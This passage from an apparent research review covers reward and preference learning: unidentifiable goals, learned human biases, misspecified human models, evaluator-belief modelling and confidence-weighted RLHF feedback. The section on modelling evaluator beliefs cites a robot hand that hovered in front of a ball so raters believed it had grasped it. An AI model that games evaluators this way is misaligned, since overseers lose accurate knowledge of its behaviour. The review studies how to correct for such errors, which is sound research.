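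Their argument doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture. If you reverse the sign of every value in any sensible explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. An agent therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. The result does depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is very short, but they would need to know the right explanation already.

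An agent that asks people about their goals still needs a human model to interpret the answers, because statements are also behaviour. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is evidence of regret only if people usually say such things when they mean them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

People can infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observation alone. The practical question is which assumptions an agent needs and how wrong they can be.

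### Learning biases, and the cost of getting them wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an agent that attributes the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

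Shah and colleagues avoided fixing the bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the agent knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the first case, the agent uses the tasks with known goals to learn how the person plans. In the second, the network starts as an optimal planner and adjusts from there.

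The tests used twelve simulated people moving around a grid with rewards on some squares. One planned optimally, and five had biases such as impatience or overconfidence that a move would succeed. The other six were the same planners with random noise in their choices. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal person | Noisily rational person |
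|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known goals | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network, learns from an optimal start | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Network, learns with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning without either assumption failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. With an assumption, learning the planner beat assuming a fixed one on average, but Shah and colleagues considered the results mixed because the network's approximate planning lost more reward than learning the bias gained. An exact planner that wrongly treated an impatient person as near-optimal still got 96% of the reward, more than either learning method. That conclusion holds only for people without random noise, because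 the exact planner did far worse on several of the people with noise.

A wrong model of human behavior can also be worse than no inference. Suppose an agent starts at even odds on whether a person, all things considered, wants to eat dessert, and it assumes that people do what they want 80% of the time. After the person eats dessert on three evenings, the agent's odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, that the person wants it. If the person was giving in to temptation, the probability the agent assigns to the truth has fallen from 50% to 1.5%.

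*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this effect in simulations. When an agent modelled systematically biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its prior. An agent given the correct type of bias but only a rough estimate of its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

They also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the agent knows the bias. In their driving example, a rational driver plans ahead and takes the same route whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals the preference. Random mistakes can help too. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer, while someone who picks it 70% of the time also reveals how close the options are. Every type of bias they tried, except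 a distorted sense of gains and losses, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

This goes further than the earlier result that a known distortion of confidence reports loses no information. Unlike the distortion of a number, a bias in planning can add information, because it can make behaviour depend on goals that would otherwise have no effect on it. Both results require the agent to know the distortion. Chan and colleagues could ensure this only because they simulated the people. They explain that with real people, experimenters would have to infer the goals themselves, and could be wrong about which biases affected the answers.

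No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the agent to badly wrong goals. But the proof relies on a person with odd behaviour, which departs from the model only at the exact actions in the record. For example, a driver might favour 12.3 degrees more than the model predicts, but not 12.2 or 12.4.

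The encouraging result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the person's goals, has a single peak with at least a certain sharpness, c. Roughly, if a person comes to value something more and an action becomes less likely as a result, valuing it still more won't make that action likely again. Then

expected squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model from the person

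where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on false reporter models. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Hong and colleagues found that small model errors were also mostly harmless in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including with demonstrations by real people. Their proof takes for granted that the data would identify the goals if the model were right. It therefore shows that better human models are worth building, but doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions.

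### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Sometimes the person knows what they want but is wrong about what happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, but people gave it good ratings because it looked like a grasp.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit such a rating to what the evaluator believed they saw. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, each with a fixed value, so that

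score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × value of that feature)

The true worth of the behaviour follows the same formula, but uses the actual strength of each feature instead of the believed strength. If the agent knows what the evaluator believed in each case, it can use the scores to solve for the values.

Suppose the evaluator cares whether the robot grasps the ball and whether it scratches the ball. They give a 5 to a video in which they believe both happened. The two values must add up to 5, but they could be 8 and −3, or 5 and 0. If the evaluator then gives an 8 to a video in which they believe the robot grasped the ball without scratching it, the values must be 8 and −3. The agent can then work out that hovering in front of the ball is worth 0, even if the evaluator gives a video of hovering an 8.

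Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed they saw. They call such a belief model complete. After the first video alone, the model would be complete only if every real grasp came with a scratch.

Under this approach, whether an agent should correct for an evaluator's overconfidence depends on what the agent is inferring. Suppose an evaluator values a grasp without a scratch at 8, is 90% sure that a video shows one, and so scores the video 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, but is right about only 60% of such videos. The agent should recalibrate the 90% to 60% when judging whether the robot grasped the ball, but use the original 90% when inferring how much the evaluator values a grasp, because that belief produced the score. Using 60% there would give a value of 7.2/0.6 = 12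 instead of 8.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides experimental evidence that beliefs affect this kind of feedback. In its study, people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. The study led some of them to expect a safe driver and others an unsafe one, and this significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

An agent will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and nobody has a list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré therefore use a weaker requirement, belief model covering. A model covers the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true one allows. If it is also complete, the agent can use it in place of the true model. For example, an evaluator may care about grasping the ball, while the agent's model has separate features for grasping it with the left hand and the right hand.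 This model covers the evaluator's because it can give both features the same value. A model whose only feature is the distance from hand to ball does not, since a hand can be close to the ball without holding it.

More detailed models cover more people, but they also need more varied feedback. If the evaluator saw only left-handed grasps, a model with one feature for grasping would still determine the value of a right-handed grasp, but the two-handed model would not. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from large pretrained models, whose internal features may translate into human ones. Their paper is theoretical, and they describe this proposal as preliminary.

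### Estimating goals and reliability together

The annotators who compare a language model's answers differ in expertise and attention, so giving them all the same β is a poor approximation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets β depend on information about the annotator and estimates it together with the value of the answers.

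Choices depend only on the product of an annotator's rationality and the difference in value between the answers, so the method needs an anchor. Liu and colleagues write each annotator's rationality as a known part plus a part to estimate, and the known part can't be zero for everyone. Suppose 70% of novices and 90% of experts prefer answer A to answer B, which gives log-odds of 0.85 and 2.20. If the agent assumes that novices have a rationality of 1, the value difference is 0.85 and experts have a rationality of 2.6. If it assumes that novices have a rationality of −1, so that they tend to pick the worse answer, the model fits the data equally well, but B is the better answer and experts are worse judges than novices. The anchor is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

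The estimation alternates between updating the values with rationality held fixed and updating rationality with the values held fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to the truth if it starts close enough and the two sets of estimates don't depend too strongly on each other. They also derive confidence intervals, which let an agent be cautious when choosing among answers. If one answer has an estimated value of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 1.8 ± 0.4, a cautious agent chooses the second, because its lower limit is 1.4 rather than 0.5.

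The model assumes that everyone shares the same values and differs only in how reliably they act on them. If older annotators sincerely prefer short answers and younger ones prefer long answers, the model can fit the difference only by assigning one group negative rationality. An agent using the model would then treat the minority group's preference as a mistake.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses repeated labels instead of information about the annotators. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates the true preferences and each annotator's error rates together, and it has the same weakness when annotators share an error. When annotators legitimately disagree, there may be no single true preference to find.

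### Feedback labelled with confidence

Several recent systems ask people how sure they are of each preference and use the answer directly. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people each made 40 comparisons between pairs of vibrations from a game controller and rated their confidence in each comparison from 1 to 5. The model converts each rating into an amount of random noise, from 9.0 for a rating of 1 to 0.01 for a rating of 5. The table shows what these noise levels imply if one vibration is better by one unit of value, ignoring a small allowance for other errors.

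| Confidence rating | Assumed noise | Chance of choosing the better vibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

A rating of 5 therefore counts as near-proof, even when the vibrations are almost equally good. If an overconfident person gives a 5 to choices they would reverse one time in ten, a single mistaken choice can distort the model far more than several accurate ratings of 3 can correct.

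Zhang and colleagues set the noise levels using pilot studies and simulations, and applied the same levels to everyone. Their simulated user always chose the better vibration and reported confidence proportional to the difference in value, so the simulation can only show that the method works when confidence is reliable. They report that the model predicted real participants' choices accurately, which is encouraging, but overall accuracy doesn't show that the model weights each rating correctly.

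*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) takes stated confidence even more literally, treating a researcher's confidence in a choice as the probability that the chosen option is better. It weights each comparison by twice the distance between this probability and 50%, so "90%" gets a weight of 0.8 and "60%" gets 0.2. If the researcher's "90%" should be 60%, the comparison counts four times as much as it should. The damage is limited because the weights affect only how the system's performance is scored. Training uses the unweighted choices.

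Another approach is to filter answers by confidence. The self-driving study kept only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, to remove confusion and guesswork. This is reasonable if everyone uses the confidence scale the same way. But if cautious people claim extreme confidence in 10 of every 100 answers and overconfident people in 60, the filter keeps six times as many answers from each overconfident person.

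Khorasani and colleagues use labels for preference strength instead of confidence. Their method trains a language model to separate two answers by a wider margin when the annotator stated a stronger preference, and it also estimates how noisy the comparisons are for each prompt. Another model rated the resulting answers above those from ordinary training in 65% to 68% of comparisons. The method also corrects for answer length, so this result doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the estimated noise may reflect unclear prompts or errors in their auxiliary models as well as annotators' uncertainty.

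It is hard to find a study that tests whether annotators' confidence in their own preferences is calibrated. Khorasani and colleagues come close by examining whether a stronger stated preference predicts that other annotators will agree. But someone with unusual tastes can be rightly sure of a choice that few others would make. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compares machine judges' confidence with the share of ten labels favouring each answer. Those labels come from another AI model, because few datasets contain enough human judgements of the same comparison.

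A direct test would show people the same comparisons again after a delay and see how often they repeated their choice at each level of confidence. It would measure only consistency, though, and the result would depend on people having stable preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. It recommends confidence calibration as one possible remedy, but people who accept the opposite of their own choice may have no settled preference for their confidence to match.

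Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations are of this kind, especially on questions about values, where people often make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter has to be used with care, because people can be inconsistent when a question is hard and consistent when they always make the same mistake.
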